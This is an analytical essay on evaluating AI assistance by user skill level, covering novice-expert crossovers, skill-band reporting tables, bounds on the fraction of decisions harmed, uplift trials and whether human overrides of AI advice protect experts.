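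In the other experiment, Kim and Moon gave 349 South Korean students tasks in reading and writing, mathematics and computational thinking. ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, significantly lowered scores in mathematics, especially among weaker students, who could not tell its wrong answers from right ones. This result fits none of the three patterns, because AI lowered the average and harmed weaker students most. It shows that novices can be the ones at risk when they rely on an assistant whose mistakes they can't recognise.

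Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues reviewed experiments and found that less skilled people tend to gain most from AI on simple, well-defined tasks. Results on complex tasks are more mixed and sometimes favour the skilled. More than 70% of the experiments used simple tasks, so AI may narrow skill gaps more often in published trials than at work.

The tasks are also short. Participants in the Argentine experiment took an average of 21 minutes. Those in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025), a trial with more than 500 consultants, managers and data analysts, took about 26 minutes per task. In that time, an expert may have little chance to use knowledge that a novice lacks, such as what a particular client will accept. As in coding, trials of longer projects could show larger gains for experts, or larger losses if a poor first draft set the direction for weeks of work.

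### What newer models change

Most of these trials used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and even the GPT-4.1 model in the Argentine experiment is well behind current models. The trials' estimates of the average benefit and of some harms are out of date. A current model would probably read the interview notes and solve the consultants' brand problem, and it would make far fewer of the mathematical mistakes that misled the Korean students.

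Better models should also reduce losses among experts who follow advice, because fewer experts will be better than the AI. A top law student who lost marks by following GPT-4 might gain by following a model that writes better exam answers than she does, which would turn a crossover into levelling. But the gap between strong and weak users might not keep shrinking as models improve. Cruces and colleagues cite a theoretical model by Benzell and Myers in which inequality can both rise and fall as AI improves, depending on which tasks AI can do well and whether the same people are good at the remaining ones.

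The loss among advertising experts is harder to predict because it may depend on more than the quality of the draft. In an experiment by Doshi and Hauser with 293 people who wrote very short stories, AI made the stories more creative on average but also more alike. An advertisement has to stand out, so even a very good draft could be a poor starting point if competitors use the same model.

Repeating Chen and Chan's experiment with a current model would help separate these explanations. If experts no longer lost clicks when using the ghostwriter, the original loss was likely due to the weakness of GPT-4's drafts. If they still did worse, even though the drafts attracted as many clicks as the experts' own ads, the likely cause would be how people work from a draft. The researchers should also test the AI's unedited drafts to show whether the experts improved them or made them worse.

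## Reporting effects by skill in a safety evaluation

Several trials in medicine, coding and office work do not show whether the best users did worse with AI, even though the researchers probably had the data to find out. One extra table in each report would show the results for that group.

### A model report

Suppose an evaluator tests the case-sorting assistant on 20 novices and 20 experts, using a separate pre-test to assign them to skill bands. Each person judges 50 cases with the assistant and 50 without it, so each band makes 1,000 decisions with it and 1,000 without. The assistant gets 85% of cases right. In the assisted cases, people record a first answer before they see its advice. The figures below are invented.

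| Result | Novices | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| People in the trial | 20 | 20 |
| Accuracy, without → with | 65% → 75% | 95% → 90% |
| Assistance effect in points (95% confidence interval) | +10 (6 to 14) | −5 (−7.3 to −2.7) |
| Decisions changed from right to wrong | 2.5% | 6% |
| Decisions changed from wrong to right | 12.5% | 1% |
| Serious errors per 1,000 decisions, without → with | 70 → 60 | 10 → 30 |
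| Accuracy where the assistant was right, without → with | 71% → 85% | 98% → 99% |
| Accuracy where the assistant was wrong, without → with | 33% → 17% | 80% → 40% |

Across all 40 people, accuracy rises from 80% to 82.5%, a gain of 2.5 points with an interval of 0.2 to 4.8. On its own, this result would look like a modest success. The intervals treat every decision as independent. A real analysis should account for the similarity between decisions made by the same person, which would usually widen the intervals.

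The row on serious errors can change the verdict. Total errors fall from 400 to 350 across the two bands, but serious errors rise from 80 to 90, because the experts' extra mistakes are worse than the ones the novices avoid. To fill in this row, the evaluator has to define a serious error before the trial and have the errors graded by someone who doesn't know who had the assistant.

The last two rows show where the experts' loss comes from. Experts gain slightly when the assistant is right but lose half their right answers when it is wrong. A reader can also use these rows to estimate the effect of an upgrade. If a new version were wrong in 5% of cases instead of 15%, and people responded to it the same way, experts would lose about one point instead of five and novices would gain about 13. This estimate is rough because the new version's remaining errors could be harder to spot.

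An evaluator should also report how often each band used the assistant. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (Lobentanzer, 2026) describes a trial of 238 doctors, some of whom had access to software that drafts notes from consultations while the rest worked as usual. Those with access used it in only 30% to 34% of visits. If experts score five points lower when they use an assistant but use it for a third of their cases, having access lowers their overall score by only about 1.7 points. An employer deciding whether to buy the assistant needs to know the effect of having access, while an expert deciding whether to open it needs to know the effect of using it.

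### The user mix

The average effect depends on who the users are:

Average effect = (novices' share × 10) − (experts' share × 5)

Suppose an assistant raises novices' accuracy by 10 points and lowers experts' accuracy by 5. Average accuracy rises by 4 points if 60% of users are novices and the rest are experts, but falls by 2 points if 80% are experts. Two hospitals could therefore run sound trials of the same product and reach opposite conclusions, and neither result means much unless the hospital reports its mix of novices and experts.

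The novice and expert shares should be shares of decisions, not people. If 60% of users are novices but each expert handles twice as many cases as each novice, novices make 43% of the decisions, and weighting by decisions instead of people lowers the average gain from 4 points to 1.4.

Trials often have a different mix of skill levels from the workplaces that rely on them. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* notes that records of real AI use come mostly from skilled workers, while controlled learning experiments mostly recruit students and novices. If the assistant helps novices more, the average from such an experiment would overstate the benefit to skilled workers. In one study that Lobentanzer reviews, note-drafting software saved time mainly for doctors who had been slow at writing notes, and efficient ones gained very little. A clinic whose doctors already write notes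 efficiently should therefore not expect the average saving.

The mix of participants can also shift during a trial, as when METR lost developers who would not work without AI. Becker and colleagues add that their time measurements were unreliable for developers who ran several AI agents at once. If experts work this way more often than novices, the measurement error will differ between skill bands. The evaluator should report refusals, dropouts and unusable measurements separately for each band.

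Reweighting corrects for the number of novices and experts, but it is valid only if each band would respond in the new setting as it did in the trial. Experts at a specialist hospital, for example, may see harder cases, on which the assistant is wrong more often. In that case, the rows that report effects separately for right and wrong advice are more useful than the overall effect for each band.

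### Changes at the top of the score distribution

Some researchers estimate an assistant's effect on the best people by comparing the best scores with and without it. This can hide a loss. Suppose three writers score 60, 75 and 90 alone, and 75, 90 and 75 respectively with an assistant. The top score is 90 in both conditions, but the writer who was best alone scores 15 points lower with the assistant.

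A change at a given quantile (a position in the ranking, such as the top 10%) equals the effect on the people at that position only if the assistant leaves everyone's rank unchanged. An assistant that helps novices and harms experts is likely to change ranks. When one group has the assistant and another does not, the evaluator cannot tell from the two sets of scores whether this happened. The evaluator should use the pre-test to identify the strongest people in each group, then compare those who had the assistant with those who did not.

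### Limits on the fraction harmed

Suppose success rises from 80% to 85% with an assistant. The success rates alone don't show whether the assistant prevented failure in 5% of cases and caused it in none, or prevented it in 20% and caused it in 15%.

No more than 15% of cases can have gone from success to failure, because every such case ends in failure and only 15% of cases do. The lowest possible figure is zero, since the rise in success requires no losses at all. In general:

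Lowest fraction harmed = the larger of 0 and (success without − success with)

Highest fraction harmed = the smaller of (success without) and (1 − success with)

These limits hold however success with the assistant is related to success without it. They are the tightest an evaluator can derive from the two success rates alone, and a larger trial would only measure those rates more precisely. *Estimation of Treatment Harm Rate via Partitioning* (2025) credits Gadbury and colleagues with first deriving them in 2004.

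Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, gives the tightest possible limits when the evaluator also knows something about each person or case. The method is to calculate the limits within each group and then average them. In the model trial, with equal numbers of decisions from novices and experts, this gives:

| Success rates available | Lowest fraction harmed | Highest fraction harmed |
|---|---|---|
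| Overall only | 0% | 17.5% |
| By skill band | 2.5% | 17.5% |
| By skill band, and by whether the assistant was right | 4.25% | 13.75% |

Reporting the skill bands separately shows that the assistant harmed some decisions, because experts did five points worse with it. Adding the assistant's own accuracy further narrows the range for how many decisions it could have harmed, raising the minimum and lowering the maximum.

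According to *Estimation of Treatment Harm Rate via Partitioning*, the right split into two groups can reach the tightest lower limit. Under Kallus's formula, that split puts everyone with a positive average effect in one group and everyone with a negative average effect in the other. Two skill bands can therefore be enough if the boundary is where the predicted effect changes sign. If the advice formula holds, this happens where users are as accurate as the assistant, which may be far from the median user's skill level.

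Kallus extends the limits to outcomes other than success and failure, such as scores. If 30% of people score below 80 without an assistant and 42% do with it, at least 12% of people must have fallen below 80 because of it, even if nobody can identify them.

### What repeated measurement adds

If people record a first answer before they see the advice, evaluators can see directly which decisions changed. In the model trial, this method gives an overall figure of 4.25%, the average of 2.5% and 6%. This equals the lower limit in the last row of the table because the trial assumes that advice only moves people towards the assistant's answer. The true figure will be higher if some people react against correct advice, if the advice distracts them into a new error, or if they take less care over first answers because they expect help.

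Having people judge the same case twice, weeks apart, avoids that problem, but people contradict themselves even when nothing has changed. Suppose 8% of cases go from right to wrong between an unaided reading and an assisted one. If 5% also go from right to wrong between two unaided readings, the assistant probably accounts for only about three percentage points. A trial with repeated readings should therefore include some repeats without the assistant to measure this inconsistency.

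Repeated measurement can also estimate the share of people harmed, which differs from the share of decisions made worse. An assistant could make a few of everyone's decisions worse while leaving each person better off overall. But counting the people who scored lower with the assistant would greatly exaggerate the harm, because nearly half would score lower by chance even if the assistant had no effect on anyone. For an expert whose true accuracy falls from 95% to 90%, 50 cases in each condition estimate the change with a margin of error of about ten points. With 500 cases in each condition, the margin is about three points, which is small enough to detect the fall.

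### The cost of comparing skill bands

Suppose a trial has just enough people to detect the average effect. Two equal skill bands would each contain half of those people, so the estimated effect in each band would have twice the variance of the estimated average effect. Subtracting one band's estimate from the other's adds their variances, so the difference has four times the variance of the average. Detecting a difference as large as the average effect therefore takes four times as many people, and detecting a difference half that size takes sixteen times as many.

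*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the same factor of four. It suggests planning for an average effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations when earlier evidence is lacking, and treating new findings as firm only if the p-value is below 0.005. If a random half of the participants get the assistant, a trial needs about 330 people for an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of 0.4 at that threshold. Detecting a difference of 0.4 between the effects in two skill bands takes about 1,300 people, and a difference of 0.2 takes about 5,300, sizes that few trials of AI assistance reach.

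Detecting a crossover can take far fewer people than you would expect from these figures, because opposite effects cancel in the average but not in the difference between skill bands. In the model trial, the average effect is 2.5 points and the difference between bands is 15, six times as large. If scores are equally noisy in both bands, detecting that difference takes only a ninth as many people as detecting the average. A trial large enough to detect a small average benefit is therefore also large enough to detect a large crossover. Subtle differences, such as a gain of six points for novices and four for experts, take many more people to detect.

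The guidelines recommend testing whether effects differ between subgroups instead of testing each subgroup separately. This prevents the common mistake of concluding that an assistant works for only one group because that group's result is significant and the other's isn't. But effects also differ between skill bands under levelling, where the assistant helps novices more than experts without harming experts. To show whether experts are harmed, an evaluation therefore still needs to report the effect on experts and its interval.

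An evaluation that finds no loss may have missed one. To rule out an unacceptable loss, the evaluator should choose the largest acceptable loss in advance and check that every loss in the interval is smaller. Suppose experts are 95% accurate and the largest acceptable loss is two percentage points. If the assistant really makes no difference, the evaluator needs about 1,900 expert decisions with the assistant and 1,900 without for an 80% chance of passing this check. Thirty-eight experts could provide that many with 50 decisions each per condition, if decisions by the same person were independent.

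An evaluator can reduce the number of participants needed by recruiting a higher proportion of experts than the workplace has, then reweighting the results to match the workplace. Having everyone work both with and without the assistant also helps, for the same reasons this design is popular in radiology. For trials with fewer than 500 people, the guidelines recommend randomising within levels of expertise and familiarity with AI, so that the comparison is fair at each level.

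### Whether subgroup results are just noise

Many statisticians rightly distrust subgroup results. If an assistant has no effect and an evaluator tests ten independent subgroups at the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%. The 50-reader mammography trial shows how a striking loss can appear when researchers choose the cutoff after seeing the data.

That is a reason to restrict the analysis by skill rather than omit it. Before the trial starts, the evaluator can name two or three skill bands, the outcome and the expected direction of the effect. Unlike with most subgroups, the advice formula predicts who should do worse and in which cases. If only people more accurate than the assistant did worse, and only in cases where it was wrong, the result would be hard to dismiss as a chance finding from searching the data. The report can still include unplanned findings,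 labelled as suggestions for the next trial.

An evaluator who tests several outcomes should also correct for the number of tests. Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. Controlling the false discovery rate, the expected share of false findings among those reported as real, misses fewer real effects. A strict correction makes sense for claims of benefit, but when testing for harm it makes real losses more likely to go unreported. If regulators required the p-value of 0.005 that the guidelines suggest before acting on harm, the requirement would protect careless developers.

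Shrinkage is another remedy for noise. It pulls each band's estimate towards the overall average, and pulls harder when the estimate is less precise:

Adjusted effect = w × band's effect + (1 − w) × average effect

Here w is the variance of true effects between bands, divided by the sum of that variance and the squared standard error of the band's estimate. Suppose true effects vary between bands with a standard deviation of four points, the average effect is a gain of two points, and experts appear to lose five. If the standard error of the estimate for experts is also four points, w is 0.5 and the adjusted loss is 1.5 points. If it is one point, w is 0.94 and the adjusted loss is 4.6 points.

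Shrinking each skill band's estimated effect towards the overall average makes the estimates more accurate on average, but it can hide harm to experts. Experts are often the smallest band, so their estimate moves most, and it moves towards an average that novices dominate. A better model would shrink each band's effect towards a line relating effect to skill, which allows for a loss among experts. Whichever model the evaluator chooses, the report should also include each band's unadjusted effect.

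A different criticism is that small studies should not aim for statistical tests at all. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues for detailed measurements at many stages of a task, and for observing how people use the AI, instead of a single test of whether it helped. This is good advice for a trial with six experts, since watching them abandon correct answers could reveal more than a wide confidence interval. The interval is still necessary, because observing six people can show how an expert came to make an error but not how common such errors are.

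But researchers can report a result without claiming it is real. If the experts' effect is −5 with an interval from −15 to +5, readers should see that the trial did not establish whether experts gained or lost. Leaving the row out would let them assume that the average applies to everyone. If the row is published, later researchers could also pool it with uncertain rows from other trials.

### Reporting rules in medicine

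Guidelines for clinical AI ask for descriptions of users more often than for results by skill. CONSORT-AI, published as *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence*, adds 14 items to the standard checklist for randomised trials and requires researchers to state the AI's purpose and intended users. *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy*, a recent review, describes the guideline as also covering human–AI interaction, the skills users need and the analysis of errors. None of the 14 items requires researchers to report the effect at each level of user skill, so a trial report could satisfy them all without revealing a crossover.

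*Guidelines for clinical trial protocols for interventions involving artificial intelligence* sets out SPIRIT-AI, the companion guideline for trial protocols. A protocol would be a natural place to commit to skill bands, because it fixes the analysis before anyone sees results.

The DECIDE-AI checklist, reproduced in *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?*, is for small, early studies in real clinics. It covers intended users, the number of users, safety outcomes and human factors. Researchers often ignore it. *Artificial intelligence-driven decision support for patients with acute respiratory failure* reviewed six clinical evaluations and found that they reported a median of 3.5 of the 17 AI-specific items. Only one described its users, so readers of the other five could not tell what mix of users took part. None of the six stated whether the AI, the equipment or the users had made any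 errors.

In the United States, makers of software that helps doctors read images often support their applications with multi-reader, multi-case studies. Several doctors read the same images with and without the software, and the analysis allows for variation between readers and between images. Guidance from the Food and Drug Administration on computer-assisted detection recommends readers who represent the intended users, which partly addresses the user mix. But the main result is usually the average improvement across readers. If eight of ten readers gain three points each and the two best lose five each, the average still rises by 1.4. Listing each reader's scores with and without the software would take little extra work and would at least show that the best two declined.

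*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* comes much closer to the model report. It recommends specifying subgroups by baseline skill in advance and warns that averages can hide harm. It also recommends reporting effect sizes with intervals, the range of individual effects, and harms such as over-reliance and loss of skill. However, it is a proposal from researchers that nobody enforces, and it says nobody has yet tested whether following it improves trials. It also does not call for separate results for cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong.

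### Uplift trials by AI developers and evaluators

AI developers and outside evaluators run "uplift" trials to measure how much a model improves people's performance. Many of these trials concern misuse, such as whether a model could help someone without training do dangerous laboratory work. In misuse trials, a gain among novices is a bad outcome and the fraction of users helped matters more than the fraction harmed, but the statistical problems are the same as in other trials of AI assistance.

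*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), one of the largest such trials, randomly assigned 153 novices to eight weeks of internet access, either alone or with language models. The researchers registered their plan in advance, and assessors did not know who had used AI. On the main outcome, 5.2% of participants with AI succeeded, compared with 6.6% of those without it. Taken at face value, these rates mean that AI could have helped between 0% and 5.2% of participants, because nobody who failed with AI counts as helped.

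The trial also shows how easily a subgroup analysis can end up with too little data. The researchers had expected success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but there were so few successes that they could test for subgroup differences on only one task. On that task, they found no significant difference by earlier biology experience (p = 0.27) or reasoning ability (p = 0.90). This does not show that skill makes no difference, because most participants were near the bottom of the experience scale and the trial was comparing novices with slightly more experienced novices.

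Hong and colleagues also used a form of shrinkage called partial pooling, which lets results on one task inform the estimates for others. They estimated a 1.4-fold increase in success on a typical task, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The pooled estimate is more informative than five separate weak tests, but it relies on the tasks having something in common.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) shows the value of recording whether advice was right. It is a later reanalysis of participants' notebooks and conversations with the AI. The original coding suggested that 56 people with AI had passed an early, purely computational step, but only 12 completed the whole task, so lack of manual skill looked like the main obstacle. The notebooks showed that only 29 had really passed that step, and the AI had often given wrong advice on it. The success rate among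 those who could have completed the rest was therefore about 41%, not 21%. This suggests that the weak overall result was partly due to the quality of the advice, which later models could improve.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), ten people alternated between working with and without AI, while 47 others each worked in one condition. The statistical models allowed for differences between people and questions, and the researchers controlled the false discovery rate across sets of questions. Novices with AI outperformed experts without it on three of the four sets that allowed the comparison. No experts worked with AI, so its effect on them could have been positive, zero or negative. The result is therefore not evidence of a crossover, or even of levelling.

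The paper describes earlier uplift studies as having as few as eight to ten participants. *The Rice Blast Experiment Buried in Fable 5's Safety Report* (2026) describes an Anthropic trial with six biology PhDs, some of whom specialized in the task's subject. All six used the same model. This design can compare specialists with generalists when both have AI, but it can't show how much AI changed either group's performance. Measuring that would also require specialists and generalists working without AI.

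METR's pilot comparing two models on one research task has the same gap. Adding skill bands would at least show whether a model upgrade helps novices more than experts.

Reporting standards for developers only partly cover these trials. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for the safety evaluations in model reports, was written mainly for benchmark tests of models, but it lists problems specific to uplift studies. Participants may use the AI less than the researchers expected, or rely on it too much, and training them to use it can distort the comparison if only one group benefits. All three problems could vary with skill. Experts could score poorly because they never opened the assistant or because they followed it blindly, and a report should distinguish these cases.

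### Which number should govern a release decision

In the model trial, the assistant would be released if judged by its average effect but not if judged by its effect on experts. If the effects are weighted by their consequences, the decision depends on how bad a serious error is. A developer or regulator should choose between these rules before seeing the results, because afterwards they will tend to pick the one that gives the most convenient answer.

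The average is useful because it counts every decision equally. A patient whose doctor is a novice has as strong a claim to a correct diagnosis as one whose doctor is an expert. The average is also the most precise of the three figures, which makes it harder to manipulate by choosing a favourable subgroup. It works well when errors are about equally harmful and the mix of users is known and stable, but badly when experts handle the most dangerous cases or the mix could change after release.

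The argument for giving the worst-affected group a veto is that its members can object that they were doing better before. Experts may also be the last check on everyone else's work, so their decline can spread. But if any loss is enough for a veto, a one-point loss among a few experts could block a tool that saves many lives. With enough subgroups, one will also appear to do worse by chance. Evaluators therefore need a small number of skill bands and an agreed margin of loss.

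A rule that protects the group that loses most can give a different result from one that protects the group that ends up worst off. In the model trial, experts lose most, at five points, but still get 90% right, while novices start at 65%. A rule that aimed to raise the lowest accuracy would therefore favour release. The rule also cannot apply to the worst-affected decisions instead of groups, because nearly any imperfect assistant would fail it. With 4.25% of decisions going from right to wrong, the worst-affected tenth of decisions lose 42.5 percentage points on average, by a formula of the kind that Kallus gives.

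The consequence-weighted total adds up the harm from all errors, with more weight on serious ones. Of the three, it is the closest to what most people want from a safety decision, but people can dispute the weights. It therefore helps to report the break-even weight, at which the answer changes, because people who disagree about the exact weight may still agree on whether it is above or below that point. With equal numbers of decisions in each band, the assistant prevents 60 minor errors and causes ten serious ones per 2,000 decisions, so it does more harm than good if a serious error is more than six times as bad as a minor one. Where novices make 60% of the decisions, the break-even weight rises to 21.

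This total is hard to estimate because serious errors are rare. A difference between 10 and 30 serious errors in 1,000 decisions is fairly clear, but many trials would have only one or two in each condition. The developer would then have to guess how often ordinary errors turn into serious ones.

On balance, the consequence-weighted total is the best main criterion, with a limit on the loss in each skill band as a safeguard. The total weighs gains for novices against losses for experts, and the limit catches losses that the total could hide because its weights are uncertain. The average is still worth reporting, but it should decide the matter only where errors are about equally serious.

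The assistant could also be released only to novices. In the model trial, this would raise average accuracy to 85%, compared with 82.5% if everyone had it, and cut serious errors to 70. Kallus analyses policies like this, which give each group the option that works better for it on average. Some individuals could still be worse off under such a policy, and trial data can rarely rule that out.

A hospital or company could adopt this policy if it tested its staff and retested them as novices improved. The developer of a general chatbot usually can't, because it doesn't know how skilled its users are at each task. But it can publish the effect for each skill band so that employers can apply the numbers to their own staff.

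## Whether letting users override the assistance solves the problem

Experts who are free to override the assistant should lose nothing by having it, provided that they know when it is wrong, act on that knowledge, and can do so in time and with little effort.

An override can protect experts only if they know that the assistance is making them do worse, and earlier trials give reason to doubt that they will. Readers in the mammography studies were free to ignore the program, yet they seem to have lost about 39% of their correct answers on cancers it failed to mark. Developers in METR's 2025 trial kept using AI that slowed them down without realizing it.

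### How well an expert has to judge advice

An expert can benefit from advice without catching every mistake, as long as she follows wrong advice sufficiently less often than right advice. The advice model shows how much less often.

Suppose the user and the AI make mistakes independently of each other. The user is wrong and the AI right in (1 − h) × a of cases, and the user is right and the AI wrong in h × (1 − a) of cases. Advice therefore helps if r1 × (1 − h) × a is larger than r0 × h × (1 − a), which gives the break-even condition:

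r0 / r1 < (1 − h) × a / [h × (1 − a)]

The table shows this limit for users and AIs of different accuracy.

| User's unaided accuracy | Limit on r0 / r1 with an AI at 85% | Limit on r0 / r1 with an AI at 98% |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 3.1 | 26 |
| 90% | 0.63 | 5.4 |
| 95% | 0.30 | 2.6 |
| 99% | 0.06 | 0.49 |

An expert who is 95% accurate benefits from the advice of an AI that is 85% accurate only if she accepts wrong advice at less than about 30% of the rate at which she accepts right advice. If she accepts 80% of the right advice she disagrees with, she can accept just under 24% of the wrong advice before her accuracy falls. If she accepted 39% of the wrong advice, the rate in the mammography studies, her accuracy would fall by about 1.3 percentage points even if she accepted all the right advice.

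The condition is stricter for her when she and the AI make the same mistakes. If the AI also makes three of her five mistakes per hundred cases, its advice could correct two mistakes and cause 12 new ones. The limit then falls from 0.30 to 0.17.

A limit above 1 means that advice helps even someone who can't tell good advice from bad. If the same expert blindly follows an AI that is 98% accurate, her accuracy rises from 95% to 98%. If she randomly rejects half of the advice she disagrees with, she reaches only 96.5%, so overriding the AI lowers her accuracy by 1.5 points. As AI improves, experts need a better reason to reject its advice, such as information that the AI lacks.

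### Judges, managers and doctors who override

The most detailed evidence on whether professionals override recommendations well comes from bail hearings in a large city in the eastern United States. An algorithm scores the risk that a defendant will miss court or face a new arrest, and recommends release or detention. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 cases before 62 judges. The judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain, or 18% overall.

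A strict judge will see less misconduct than a lenient one just because she releases fewer people. To separate strictness from skill, the researchers compared each judge's misconduct rate with the rate they would expect if the algorithm had released the same share of defendants. Nobody can observe what detained defendants would have done if released. But the court assigned cases to judges almost at random, so the researchers could estimate this by comparing judges with different release rates.

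Angelova and colleagues found that the judges' overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. When they overrode the algorithm, 90% of the judges did worse than it, and most did no better than if they had overridden it at random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. These results depend heavily on the estimates for detained defendants. Under best-case and worst-case assumptions about those defendants, the share of judges who did worse could be anywhere from 0% to 98%. But the findings held up under several other ways of making the estimates.

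Successful and unsuccessful judges overrode at similar rates and had similar years of experience, so an evaluator can't use either measure to tell who overrides well. The two groups seem to differ in how they used information the algorithm didn't have. Unsuccessful judges gave too much weight to weak signs of risk, such as an address in another state. They also detained more low-risk defendants after another of their defendants was arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

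The study measured how well judges improved on the algorithm, not how well they decided without it. It therefore doesn't show whether experts, meaning people who perform well unaided, override the algorithm better than novices do.

*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reports a randomised trial in another court that had a different result. Judges who saw a risk tool's recommendations followed them 70% of the time, and their error rates did not differ significantly from those of judges without the tool. The tool's recommendations were less accurate than unaided judges' decisions. Forcing judges to follow them would therefore probably have made decisions worse, whereas in the other city it would probably have improved most judges' decisions.

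Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found little sign that judges rely on such tools too much. In Virginia, recommendations influenced sentencing less over time. A judge who ignores most advice, good and bad, won't suffer much from automation bias but won't gain much from a good tool either.

Overrides can also harm the people the decisions affect. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) cites research in Kentucky, where judges ignored a risk tool's recommendations for leniency more often for Black defendants than for similar white defendants. The tool, which was part of a bail reform, increased racial disparities in release.

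Angelova and colleagues cite similar results from other professions. Hiring managers who often overrode recommendations made worse hires. When doctors departed from guidelines for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, most of the departures had no measurable justification. But doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients do, perhaps because doctors know when an exception makes sense. None of these studies compared overrides by people who perform well without assistance with overrides by people who perform poorly without it.

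### Robot operators with different levels of experience

Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, did compare groups, though by experience rather than unaided performance. They asked 11 novices, 11 people with intermediate experience and five experienced operators to supervise a simulated robot exploring four tunnels. Everyone saw the same recording and could intervene once per tunnel by giving the robot a new point to head for. The researchers then simulated what the robot would have done next and measured how much of the tunnel it explored.

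Novices intervened earliest, often as soon as the robot stopped. Experienced operators gave it more time to recover and were better at directing it away from obstacles. After interventions by experienced and intermediate operators, but not by novices, the robot explored significantly more than it did alone.

Novices nonetheless rated their confidence at 7.0 out of 10, about the same as experienced operators (6.8) and well above intermediate operators (4.2). A system that lets people take over whenever they feel sure would therefore have given novices about as much control as experienced operators.

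This is only moderate evidence that experts override well. The statistical tests treated all 108 interventions as independent although each person made four, which probably makes the differences look more certain than they are. Experience also didn't always help. In one tunnel, the robot did better alone than after human intervention, because it had no serious trouble until late in the run and few people noticed the mistake it made then.

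### Time, effort and blame

A judge can take several minutes to decide whether to override a recommendation, but a driver may have less than a second to override steering guidance that fails just before a bend. Under blended control, where the car combines the driver's steering with its own, she also has to keep counteracting the car's input.

Checking advice also takes time. If a radiologist reads 60 scans a day and spends 20 seconds on each considering the AI's marks, she loses 20 minutes a day even if she never accepts a wrong mark. She may get some of that time back if the marks help her read faster, so an evaluator should measure her total reading time.

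People may also avoid overriding because they fear blame. Albright, an economist, compared bail cases in which judges did and did not receive recommendations from an algorithm. Recommendations for leniency increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. This fits the idea that a recommendation protects a judge from criticism if a defendant she releases later commits a crime. The same incentive could make an expert follow advice she thinks is wrong, because she alone is responsible if she overrides the AI and makes a mistake.

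Users who switch the assistance off don't have to decide in the moment whether to override it, but they lose good help along with bad. The Car Guide's *Young Drivers Benefit the Most From Crash Avoidance Tech, Study Finds* reports that many drivers turn off aids they find confusing or annoying, although surveys cited by the insurance researchers suggest that most leave them on. Annoyance is a poor guide to whether an aid prevents crashes. Some drivers disable lane-keeping systems because the car seems to bounce between the lane markings, even though the systems reduce lane departures. The insurance data can't show whether skilled drivers make better choices.

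### Help on demand in a chess experiment

Experts who could reject every piece of bad advice might still lose something by having help available. Poulidis, Bastani and Bastani tested this with learners in a 12-week chess-training experiment. Glessmer (2026) reports in *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025) on how Self-Regulated AI Use Hinders* that the participants were 216 chess club members with at least a year of training.

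In *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, everyone played against a chess program matched to their level. The software alerted all players when a position offered an important opportunity, without revealing the move, and gave feedback after they moved. A randomly chosen group also had a button that revealed the best move on request. They could choose not to press it, so they were as free to refuse help as users with an override.

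INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*, an article by one of the researchers, reports that players with a button for requesting AI help improved by 30% over the course, compared with 64% for those without it. Players with the button increased their requests from about five moves per game in the first week to 11 in the last. They played better during training but worse when tested without help. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning* adds that the gap remained weeks later.

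Many of the players knew the button was bad for them. When asked what kind of training they would choose in future, 40% of those who had the button chose no tips at all, the most popular answer in that group. Having the button did less harm to highly motivated players, but stronger players were no better protected than weaker ones.

Players with the button also completed 24% fewer training games. If improvement were proportional to the number of games, this would reduce a gain of 64% to about 49%, so less practice probably explains only part of the difference. The researchers found that the damage came from asking for help with positions that were difficult but within a player's ability. Help with very easy or very hard positions made little difference.

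The experiment undermines the assumption that people will refuse help when they know it is harming them. A professional who wants to keep her skills could also be tempted to use it on a busy day. But the experiment measured learning, so it doesn't show that help on demand makes established experts worse.

Chess players may also ask for feedback at the wrong moments. Riedl and Bogert's *Effects of AI Feedback on Learning, the Skill Gap, and Intellectual Diversity* analyzed data on 52,000 players from an online platform. Players were much more likely to seek AI feedback after successes than after failures, although feedback on failures improved their later performance and feedback on successes lowered it. Stronger players sought feedback more often.

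### Legal requirements for an override

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

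A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as hiring and court decisions. For AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as many medical devices, it postponed them until 2 August 2028.

Article 14 covers most of what the argument for an override assumes, including that users have knowledge, authority and a way to intervene. But it doesn't specifically require anyone to test whether overrides improve decisions or protect the most skilled users. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) argues that such policies are unlikely to prevent harm, because people are bad at judging when to depart from an algorithm. That doesn't hold for everyone, since 10% of bail judges improved on the algorithm, but the argument is still a good reason to test an override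 before relying on it.

The automatic emergency braking standard that the US road-safety regulator adopted in 2024 bars carmakers from fitting a control whose only purpose is to switch the system off, except in police vehicles. A control with another purpose may switch it off as a side effect. For example, a towing mode may do so in a car that can't brake safely by itself with a trailer. The crash data support this limit for automatic braking, but the case for a similar limit on continuous steering aids would be much weaker.

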